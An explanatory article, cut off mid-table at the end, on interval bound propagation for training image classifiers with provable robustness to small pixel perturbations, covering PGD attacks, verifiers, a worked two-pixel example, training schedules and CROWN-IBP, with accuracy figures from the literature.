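# Interval bound propagation: training image classifiers with provable robustness, and what it costs in accuracy

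## Adversarial examples, attacks and proofs of robustness

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a small range of possible inputs to a neural network and calculates a range that must contain every output the network could give for them. It is mainly used to train image classifiers. When a classifier has been trained this way, a computer can often prove that no small change to a particular picture will alter the classifier's answer. Interval arithmetic is decades old, but it became a competitive training method only when Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it at DeepMind to certify larger networks than anyone had before. Networks trained for provable robustness are generally far less accurate on unmodified images than conventional ones, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking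 Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and much of the research since 2018 has gone into reducing that loss.

### Classifiers and the box of allowed changes

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the largest logit. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, takes 784 pixel values and returns ten logits. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, takes 3,072 values. The classifier has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and usually passes the result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero.

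Training adjusts the weights so as to make a loss small, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. For each wrong class j, let the margin m_j be the logit of the true class minus the logit of class j. Then

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), with the sum over all wrong classes j.

The loss is close to zero when the true class leads every rival by a wide margin, and it rises whenever any margin shrinks.

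A network with a small average loss can still be fragile. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image, chosen so that the network misclassifies it although a person would see the same thing as before. To say anything exact about resistance to such images, one first has to fix what an attacker may do. The common choice is a perturbation radius ε, the most by which any pixel value may change, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Around an image x this gives the set

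B(x) = all images x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and every x′_i between 0 and 1.

Mathematicians call the first condition an ℓ∞ ball. It is a box with one dimension for each pixel value, so we can call it an ε-box. Image files store brightness in whole grey levels from 0 to 255, and ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) means eight grey levels, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the values can change independently. With 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, the box around a typical CIFAR-10 photograph holds about 10^3780 different images, too many to check one by one. Gowal and colleagues tested a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 83.34% of the unmodified test images correctly, but 0% once an attack could change each value by up to eight levels.

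The box is a conventional but rather crude approximation of the set of images that look the same as the original. It excludes a small rotation, for instance, because that changes many pixels by a lot. Large radii also make no sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can get right.

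### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as a problem with two nested parts. If θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true class and L for the loss, the task is to find

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization by finding the image in the box with the highest loss, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If that loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network is guaranteed to classify every image in the box correctly, because Σ exp(−m_j) is then below 1 everywhere in the box and so every margin is positive.

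The inner maximum is hard to compute. A ReLU has two states, active (it passes its input on) and inactive (it returns zero). Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear function and linear programming can solve the problem quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, because a small network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise, and a single ReLU computes it. The formula has a solution exactly when the sum of these outputs, one per clause, can reach the number of clauses. A method that was fast on every network would therefore give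 a fast method for every problem in the large class NP, and no such method is known.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also confirmed that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when their number has a fixed limit. These results concern the worst case, and the problem can be much easier for particular networks. But because of this hardness, a training procedure, which would need the inner maximum again for every image at every step, has to use an estimate that can be too high or too low.

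### From below: projected gradient descent

The first approach is to attack the network and use the worst image found. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss, starts at a random point in the box and repeats the update

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

The gradient ∇L shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss. The algorithm uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the box to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel began at grey level 120 with ε = 8/255 and is now at 127, a step of two levels up takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each. In adversarial training, the weights are updated after the last step, using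 the attacked image instead of the original.

To see how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do significantly better than PGD, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Accuracy under attack also depends on the number of steps and starting points, so it should be reported with the attack used. At ε = 0.3, their MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps from one start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

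Gowal and colleagues give an example of such an isolated point near the 1,365th image of the MNIST test set, an "eight". They attacked a medium-sized network, trained with IBP at ε = 0.1, by running 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts within that radius of the image. The network still classified the worst result as an "eight". They then used a solver that searches the whole box exhaustively if necessary, and it found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a "two".

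They give two reasons why PGD missed the successful attack. The attack sits in a corner of the box, and with a fixed step size, the projection tends to make PGD bounce between the edges without ever landing in the corner. The gradient also points towards a different, harmless region over a large part of the box. Neither is a bug in PGD, which uses local information that can be misleading.

### From above: bounds that hold for the whole box

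Certified training approaches the inner maximum from the other side. It computes, for each wrong class, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the box. Since cross-entropy rises when any margin shrinks, putting these lower limits into the loss formula gives a number that the true worst loss cannot exceed. A bound with this property is sound. For a given network and image the two estimates enclose the quantity that neither can reach:

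loss on the PGD image ≤ largest loss in the box ≤ loss computed from the bounds.

A low value on the left can miss a serious failure elsewhere in the box, as with the "eight", while a low value on the right rules one out. However, the right-hand side can be loose, because the bounds usually come from a relaxation, a simpler shape that encloses all the values a layer can take and some that it cannot. Training then penalises the network for failures that no real image could cause. IBP uses about the simplest relaxation there is, a lower and an upper limit for each unit, passed through the network layer by layer.

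A bound can be very loose on a network that wasn't trained with it in mind. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for small MNIST networks and compared it with the distances that several bounding methods could guarantee. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance, so a network that withstood ε = 0.1 would be certified only up to 0.05 at most.

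### Complete and incomplete verifiers

After training, a verifier checks the finished network one image at a time. An incomplete verifier uses only a relaxation. If its bounds show that every margin stays positive, the image is proven robust; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs and, given enough time, finds either a proof or a counterexample. The solver that turned the "eight" into a "two" was complete. Tjeng and colleagues note that, with a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some cases unresolved.

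Their own complete verifier describes the network with linear constraints, plus a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be in either state somewhere in the box. It first computes quick bounds, starting with interval arithmetic, to rule out the ReLUs whose state never changes. In one MNIST network of 4,804 ReLUs, trained with an earlier certified method, an average of 121 stayed undecided at ε = 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. A network with the same layout but trained on PGD attacks had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The training method therefore affects how easily a network's robustness can be proved, separately from how robust the network is.

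Most current complete verifiers combine bounds with branch and bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, the program splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. α,β-CROWN, which placed first among thirteen tools in the field's annual competition in 2026, works this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also note that soundness is limited in practice because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic. For an input very close to a decision boundary, the class can depend on the numerical details of the software.

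### Four accuracies and their order

Four figures describe a classifier on a test set, each of them a share of all the test images. Clean accuracy counts the images that the network classifies correctly without any change. PGD accuracy counts those that it still classifies correctly after a stated PGD attack. True robust accuracy counts those that it classifies correctly at every point of the ε-box. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified accuracy, counts those for which a verifier has proved this. For the same network and the same ε,

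certified ≤ true robust ≤ PGD ≤ clean.

The order follows from the definitions. A sound proof exists only for robust images, which gives the first inequality. If the network classifies an image correctly everywhere in the box, it also does so at whatever point PGD reaches, which gives the second. The third holds because the box contains the unmodified image, so an image that the network already gets wrong also counts as a failure under attack. Undecided images have to count against the network, or the first inequality could fail. Gowal and colleagues allowed their complete solver ten minutes per image, then tried a relaxation that needs less computation, and counted any image still undecided as vulnerable.

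The gaps can be small or large. Tjeng and colleagues measured all four quantities on MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for one radius with an earlier certified method. For these networks, their verifier determined whether each of the 10,000 test images could be successfully attacked, so the true robust accuracy is exact. The last column comes from the best bounds previously available, which were incomplete.

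| Radius ε | Clean | PGD | True robust | Certified, incomplete bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The attack overstates robustness by about a quarter of a percentage point at ε = 0.1 and by almost ten points at ε = 0.4. The incomplete bounds understate it by more at every radius, from 1.4 points at ε = 0.1 to 13.5 at ε = 0.4. For larger networks the exact column is usually missing because complete verification takes too long, which leaves only the attack's upper bound and the incomplete verifier's lower bound. If one network's PGD accuracy is then higher than another's certified accuracy, the two figures do not show which network is more robust, because the first network's true robust accuracy may be lower than reported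 and the second's may be higher.

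## How interval bounds pass through a network

In an interval pass, each unit of a network holds a lower limit l and an upper limit u instead of the single number it holds in an ordinary forward pass. These limits enclose the unit's value for every image in the ε-box. The rules for computing them come from interval arithmetic, which is best known for tracking measurement and rounding errors. For example, if a room is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long and between 1.9 and 2.1 metres wide, its area must be between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) traces IBP's rules to Moore's work in 1966.

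Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced intervals and several more precise shapes into neural network training. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the core of IBP is the same as the interval version of that method. They changed the training loss and how the last layer is handled.

### The rules for each layer

The calculation starts with a range for each pixel. A pixel with value x has the lower bound max(0, x − ε) and the upper bound min(1, x + ε), so a black pixel (x = 0) in an MNIST image has the range [0, 0.3] when ε = 0.3.

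Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine: they multiply their input z by a matrix of weights W and add a vector of biases b. For these layers it is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer then turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The centre passes through the layer just as an ordinary input would. The bias shifts the range without widening it, so it does not appear in the radius. The minus signs disappear because a negative weight turns a range around but leaves it equally wide. Take a unit that computes 2z₁ − 3z₂, with z₁ in [1, 2] and z₂ in [0, 1]. Its centre is 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and its radius is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives the range [−1, 4].

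A ReLU acts on the two limits separately, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. If l is positive, the range stays the same, and if u is negative, it shrinks to the single value zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the output range is [0, u]. Applying any other increasing function, such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, to l and u likewise gives the new lower and upper limits.

### Soundness and cost

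The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls a rule for a single operation sound if the range it returns contains every value the operation can produce from inputs in the given range.

Both rules pass this test. Suppose that every input z_i of an affine layer lies within r_i of its centre μ_i. Then for each output k,

|(Wz + b)_k − (Wμ + b)_k| = |Σ W_ki (z_i − μ_i)| ≤ Σ |W_ki| r_i = r′_k, with the sums over all inputs i,

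so the output lies within r′_k of its new centre. For an increasing function σ, l ≤ z ≤ u implies σ(l) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(u). Now take any image in the ε-box. Its pixel values lie within the starting limits, so the values in the next layer lie within the limits computed for that layer, and so on up to the logits. Nothing in the argument depends on which image it was, so the final limits hold for all of them.

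IBP is a case of abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Cousot and Cousot published in 1977. Abstract interpretation builds a sound analysis of a long calculation out of sound steps. It runs a program on simple descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves, and in IBP each description is a box. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) puts this step-by-step soundness argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean version works through a network's operations in the order the network performs them, so it also covers networks with branches.

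The affine rule is sound, and it is also exact for each unit taken alone. Output k reaches its upper limit when every z_i with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every z_i with a negative weight is at the bottom. Pixels can vary independently, so for any given unit of the first layer, some image in the ε-box reaches this limit, but from the second affine layer on, there may be no such image.

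An interval pass through an affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, one by W for the centres and one by |W| for the radii, where an ordinary pass takes only the one by W. Working with l and u directly would take four, because the positive and negative weights would each have to multiply both limits. Since these multiplications make up most of a network's computation, bounding the outputs for the whole box takes about as much computation as classifying two images, however large ε is.

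If training also uses the ordinary logits, they require a separate pass, because a ReLU can move the centre of a range away from the ordinary value. For example, a ReLU turns the range [−1, 3], centred at 1, into [0, 3], centred at 1.5, but the ReLU of 1 is 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore count the bounds as two additional passes. Finding the smallest box that contains all the outputs would take far more computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes the corresponding problem for general matrix-valued functions as intractable in most cases.

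Rounding in a computer can also invalidate the proof. The sum of [0.1, 0.8] and [0.06, 0.08] is [0.16, 0.88]. Rounded to the nearest tenth, this becomes [0.2, 0.9], which no longer contains 0.16. The standard remedy is to round lower limits down and upper limits up, which gives [0.1, 0.9]. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way. They point out that even then, the guarantee applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed one.

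### A worked example

A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to follow by hand. It has no biases, there is a ReLU after each hidden unit, and both weight matrices are

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

so each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs. For the image x = (0.7, 0.4) the hidden units are h₁ = 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The true class scores h₁ + h₂ = 1.4 and its rival scores h₁ − h₂ = 0.8, so the network classifies the image correctly by a margin of 0.6. The question is whether it still does so everywhere in the box with ε = 0.1.

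| Stage | Centres | Radii | Resulting ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels x₁, x₂ | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | [0.6, 0.8], [0.3, 0.5] |
| Hidden units h₁, h₂ | 1.1, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | [0.9, 1.3], [0.1, 0.5] |
| Scores of true class, rival | 1.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | [1.0, 1.8], [0.4, 1.2] |

Every entry of |W| is 1, so each radius is the sum of the two radii in the previous layer. The radii therefore double from one layer to the next. Both hidden ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

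The check compares the true class's lower limit, 1.0, with the rival's upper limit, 1.2. The bounds allow the rival to lead by 0.2, so the image fails the check. The loss computed from these worst-case logits is log(1 + e^0.2), about 0.80, but a guarantee requires a loss below log 2, about 0.69.

### Merging the last layer with the comparison

The certificate does not need a range for each score. It only needs to show that the rival's score minus the true class's score is negative throughout the box. That difference is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer, so the affine rule can bound it directly. If w_j and b_j are the weights and bias that produce the score of class j, and y is the true class, then the lead of class j over class y is at most

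(w_j − w_y)·μ + b_j − b_y + |w_j − w_y|·r,

where μ and r are the centres and radii of the last hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues call this the elision of the last layer, because the ranges of the individual logits drop out of the calculation.

In the example, w_j − w_y = (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (0, −2). The rival's lead is therefore −2h₂, which lies between −1.0 and −0.2 because h₂ is in [0.1, 0.5]. The rival is always behind by at least 0.2, so the image is certified. The loss falls to log(1 + e^−0.2), about 0.60. Only the last step of the calculation has changed, not the network, the image or the hidden ranges.

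Elision never gives a worse bound than the separate ranges, because |w_j − w_y| is at most |w_j| + |w_y| for every hidden unit. When a unit's weights to the two scores have the same sign, elision lowers the bound on the lead by twice the smaller weight (ignoring signs) times the unit's radius. In the example, h₁ enters both scores with weight 1 and has a radius of 0.2, so the bound falls by 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, from +0.2 to −0.2. The unit h₂ does not lower the bound, because it enters the two scores with opposite signs. Elision adds little computation, since it needs only one row of weight differences for each wrong class. Kaulen and colleagues include the comparison between scores in their definition of IBP, which they treat as a method for finding sound lower bounds on the margins.

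### The dependency problem

The separate score ranges failed because they were too wide. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so the network is linear there and each score can be written in terms of the pixels. The true class's score is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and the rival's is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The exact ranges are [1.2, 1.6] and [0.6, 1.0]. They do not overlap, and each is half as wide as the range from IBP. The ratio of exact width to IBP width, here 0.5, is the tightness that *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) uses to measure the precision of IBP.

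IBP gets its lower limit of 1.0 for the true class by taking h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.1. But h₁ reaches 0.9 only at the image (0.6, 0.3), and h₂ reaches 0.1 only at (0.6, 0.5). No image can produce both values, because the pixel x₂ would have to be 0.3 and 0.5 at once. The pairs of hidden values that real images can produce form a tilted square with corners at (0.9, 0.3), (1.1, 0.5), (1.3, 0.3) and (1.1, 0.1). This square fills half of the box, and the point (0.9, 0.1) lies outside it.

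This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. When a quantity occurs more than once in a calculation, the rules treat each occurrence as if it could vary independently. For example, x − x is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, split a network into elementary operations, one of which copies a value, turning x into the pair (x, x). If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the possible pairs form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around that line is the whole unit square, which also contains pairs whose values differ. A network makes many such copies because each unit usually feeds many units in the next layer.

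Elision deals with the copies that the last layer makes, which is enough to make the final bound exact in the example. At the image (0.6, 0.5) the scores are 1.2 and 1.0, so the rival's score does come within 0.2 of the correct class's score. In deeper networks, the bounds also lose precision before the last layer, and elision cannot recover it. If a third layer with the same weights followed the two in the example, again after a ReLU, its second unit would compute 2x₁ − 2x₂. This value lies in [0.2, 1.0], but IBP would give it the range [−0.2, 1.4]. IBP therefore could not establish that a ReLU applied to this unit is active for every image in the box, although it is.

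Xie and Alanwar give an example in which the error grows without limit in a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Each step rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length and adds a small input controlled by a number between −ε and ε. Starting from zero, the pair can never get further than about 4.7ε from zero. But the radius of the IBP box after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 13ε after 10 steps and about 22,700ε after 50. The box grows because each step tilts it and IBP then encloses the tilted box in a larger upright one, which the next step tilts again. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. It depends on the weights, and if none of the weights in this example were negative, the boxes would add no error from one step to the next.

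### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation preserves some of the dependencies between units that a box discards. It bounds each unit above and below with linear functions of the previous layer instead of two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN. For an undecided ReLU with input v in [l, u], CROWN's upper function is the straight line u(v − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower function is v if u is larger than −l, and zero otherwise. To bound an output, CROWN works backwards, replacing each unit with its upper or lower function, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only pixels are left. The largest value of a linear function p·x + q over the ε-box around an image x is then p·x + q + ε Σ|p_i|. In the worked example,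 this substitution turns the true class's score into 2x₁ and gives the exact range [1.2, 1.6].

For a ReLU with input v in [−1, 3], a box allows any output from 0 to 3, whatever v is. CROWN's two lines allow only outputs between v and 0.75(v + 1), so at v = 0 the output can be at most 0.75. However, the box has a tighter lower limit of 0, while CROWN's lower line goes down to −1. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note that one relaxation is provably tighter than the other for only a few pairs of methods, although most of them rank consistently in experiments. George and colleagues tested 30 verification problems for fully connected MNIST networks. They proved none with IBP and 6 with CROWN, while a version of CROWN that also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines found bounds good enough for 13.

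The extra precision takes more computing time. CROWN needs limits on the input of every ReLU before it can draw the lines, and finding those limits takes another substitution back to the pixels for each hidden layer. One compromise, included in Jovanović and colleagues' comparison, uses IBP's limits for the hidden layers and substitutes backward only once, from the output.

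## Training a network on its interval bounds

An interval pass takes about as much computation as classifying two images, so a training procedure can afford one for every image at every step. Gowal and colleagues turn its result into a loss by way of the worst-case logits. These give the true class its lower limit and every other class its upper limit, even if no single image could produce all those scores at once. If z stands for the ordinary logits of an image with true class y, and ẑ(ε) for the worst-case logits of the ε-box around it, the loss is

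L = κ · cross-entropy(z, y) + (1 − κ) · cross-entropy(ẑ(ε), y).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second is an upper bound on the worst loss in the box. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, balances the two. With elision, the second term uses a logit of 0 for the true class and, for each other class, the largest amount by which the bounds allow its logit to exceed the true class's.

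In the two-pixel network of the worked example, the true class leads by 0.6, so the clean loss is log(1 + e^−0.6), about 0.44. With elision, the worst-case loss is about 0.60 and the combined loss at κ = 1/2 is 0.52. Without elision, the worst-case and combined losses are 0.80 and 0.62.

The limits come from additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so the usual gradient calculation also shows how each weight affects them. Suppose the second hidden unit computes a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = 1 and b = −1 at present. The guaranteed margin is twice this unit's lower limit:

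2 × [0.7a + 0.4b − 0.1(|a| + |b|)] = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The first two terms in the brackets give the clean margin. The third deducts an amount proportional to ε for every weight, whether positive or negative. If a training step moves b from −1 to −0.5, the clean margin rises to 1.0 and the deduction falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which leaves a guaranteed margin of 0.7.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole calculation as a second network with the same depth and weights as the original. Its inputs are the two extreme images x − ε and x + ε, and its outputs are the guaranteed margins. It classifies an image correctly exactly when IBP certifies the original network on that image, so IBP training with κ = 0 is ordinary training of this second network.

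### The two schedules

Training fails if it uses the full-sized box from the first step, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0) and change both values gradually. On MNIST, ordinary training lasts for the first 2,000 of 60,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, κ falls linearly to its final value while ε rises linearly to the training radius, and both then stay fixed. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training lasts for the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps, and the gradual change takes the next 50,000. The full CIFAR-10 run is 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training images.

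The final value of κ mainly affects the balance between clean and certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues recommend 1/2, although they also tried 0 and kept whichever did better. When Zhang and colleagues reran IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ending at 1/2 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy from 41.57% to 50.99% and lowered certified accuracy from 29.19% to 27.32%. The starting value made much less difference.

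The network cannot learn without the schedule for ε. None of the MNIST networks that Gowal and colleagues trained without it got beyond 11.35% accuracy at ε = 0.4. That is the share of ones among the test digits, so these networks did no better than always answering "one".

The reason is that the bounds of an untrained network are enormous. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out how fast they grow. In a layer where each unit has n inputs, each new radius is the sum of n old radii, each multiplied by the size of a weight. The ReLU then halves the average width, because with random weights about half of what it receives lies below zero. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore changes by the factor

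gain = (n/2) × (average size of a weight, ignoring signs).

With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a widely used software library, the gain is √n/4 for a unit with n inputs. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per unit, so its gain was about 45. The ordinary values do not grow in the same way because their positive and negative contributions largely cancel, while radii are never negative and so only add up.

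When the ranges are that wide, the worst-case loss is very high for every image. Training can lower it by shrinking the weights until the output barely depends on the input, which would explain a network that always gives the same answer. Starting from ε = 0 avoids this because the widths are proportional to ε in the first layer and remain small in later layers while ε is tiny. The weights can then adjust gradually as the box grows.

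The speed at which ε is raised also matters. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, raised ε 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues on MNIST, and IBP no longer converged. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255 they kept the original pace. Clean accuracy soon reached about 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero for more than 100 epochs. In the failed MNIST run, the interval widths in the hidden layers never stabilized. They therefore added the squared widths of all layers to the loss. With this penalty, the faster MNIST ramp worked. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points higher than with plain IBP. The two methods gave comparable results by the end of training, so the penalty mainly made training faster and more stable.

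The training radius can also be larger than the test radius. A proof for a box covers every smaller box around the same image, so the larger radius keeps the proof sound and leaves some margin for images outside the training set. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The network trained at 0.4 had the highest certified accuracy at test radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and the one trained at 0.2 had the highest at 0.1. The larger training radius lowered clean accuracy, which was 98.94% for the network trained at 0.2 and 98.34% for the one trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they used a training radius 10% above the test radius.

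### Loss function and elision

Mirman and colleagues had already trained on interval bounds, but their loss applied the softplus function, log(1 + e^v), to each rival's largest possible lead v separately. Cross-entropy puts all the rivals into a single logarithm, so the gradient falls mostly on the strongest one. To separate the effect of the loss from that of elision, Gowal and colleagues trained three sizes of network on MNIST at ε = 0.4, ten times for each combination, always with the schedule for ε. The table gives the median certified accuracy according to IBP. The final check used elision in every row, so the differences come from training alone.

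| Loss on the bounds | Elision in training | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | No | 69.91% | 79.76% | 81.68% |
| Softplus | Yes | 73.79% | 80.04% | 81.97% |
| Cross-entropy | No | 74.33% | 81.90% | 83.61% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 75.06% | 81.98% | 83.67% |

Cross-entropy helped at every size, by about two points in the larger networks. Elision added almost four points to the small network under softplus but less than a tenth of a point to the medium and large networks under cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues conclude that the weights of networks with more capacity can adapt to give tight bounds even without elision. Elision still made the larger networks' results more consistent. With cross-entropy, it halved the range spanned by the middle half of the ten large networks, from 1.4 points to 0.7.

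### IBP's verdict compared with an exact solver's

If IBP's bounds stayed as loose as they are at the start of training, a trained network might be robust on many images that IBP could not certify. Gowal and colleagues tested this by checking the same networks with IBP alone and then with the complete solver described earlier. SVHN, in the last row, is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Certified by IBP alone | Certified with the solver |
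|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% |

In most rows the solver adds little. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone certifies more than 98% as many images as the solver. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver adds almost six percentage points. On MNIST, the gap is also widest at the smallest radius. This is probably because the deduction for large weights is proportional to ε, so the loss does less to tighten the network's bounds when the radius is small.

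Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the network behind the 8/255 figures was trained with an extra loss on PGD attacks. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 26.48% by IBP and 27.09% with the solver. The gap between the two checks is still small, but training with IBP alone gives certified accuracy about five points lower than in the table.

Gowal and colleagues also saw the bounds tighten during training. They trained a small network on 13 points in a plane, densely sampled the input box around one point, and plotted the resulting outputs inside their IBP bounding box. The bounding box was far larger than the set of outputs at first, but fitted it much more closely by the end of training.

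The same bound proves almost nothing about an ordinary network, whose training loss depends only on the logits. Such a network can rely on large positive and negative weights whose effects cancel on real images. The interval radii are computed from the absolute values of those weights, and the ordinary loss does nothing to keep the radii small. IBP training includes the radii in the loss. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero, so few terms contribute to the radii.

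The network adapts specifically to the bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues took MNIST networks trained with IBP and checked them with CROWN, a linear relaxation that is usually much tighter. At ε = 0.3, IBP certified 89.32% of the test images and CROWN only 34.74%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 83.24% and 0.43%. CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP because, when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, CROWN's linear lower bound may fall below zero, which the ReLU's output never does, and IBP training does not penalize that error. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that the verifier does not suit the network.

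### CROWN-IBP

The long schedules were expensive and needed careful tuning, so later researchers looked for ways to make the start of training easier. Gowal and colleagues had themselves suggested using a tighter relaxation in the early stages. CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with the compromise described earlier: IBP's limits for the hidden layers and a single backward substitution. The loss uses a mixture of two guaranteed margins:

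margin = (1 − β) · (margin from IBP) + β · (margin from CROWN-IBP).

A weighted average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the mixture stays sound. As ε rises, β falls from 1 to 0, and the last part of training uses IBP alone. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP's margin was much better than IBP's when the ramp began, but the difference shrank almost to nothing by the end, as the networks adapted to interval bounds.

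The backward substitution takes roughly as much computation as one ordinary pass per class, which is modest for ten classes. The table compares the two training methods on the largest of Gowal and colleagues' network designs, and κ falls from 1 to 0 in all cases.

| Dataset | Radius ε | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | CROWN-IBP: clean | CROWN-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.26% | 91.27% | 97.83% | 92.97% |
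| MNIST | 0.4 | 97.26% | 85.20% | 97.83% | 87.94% |
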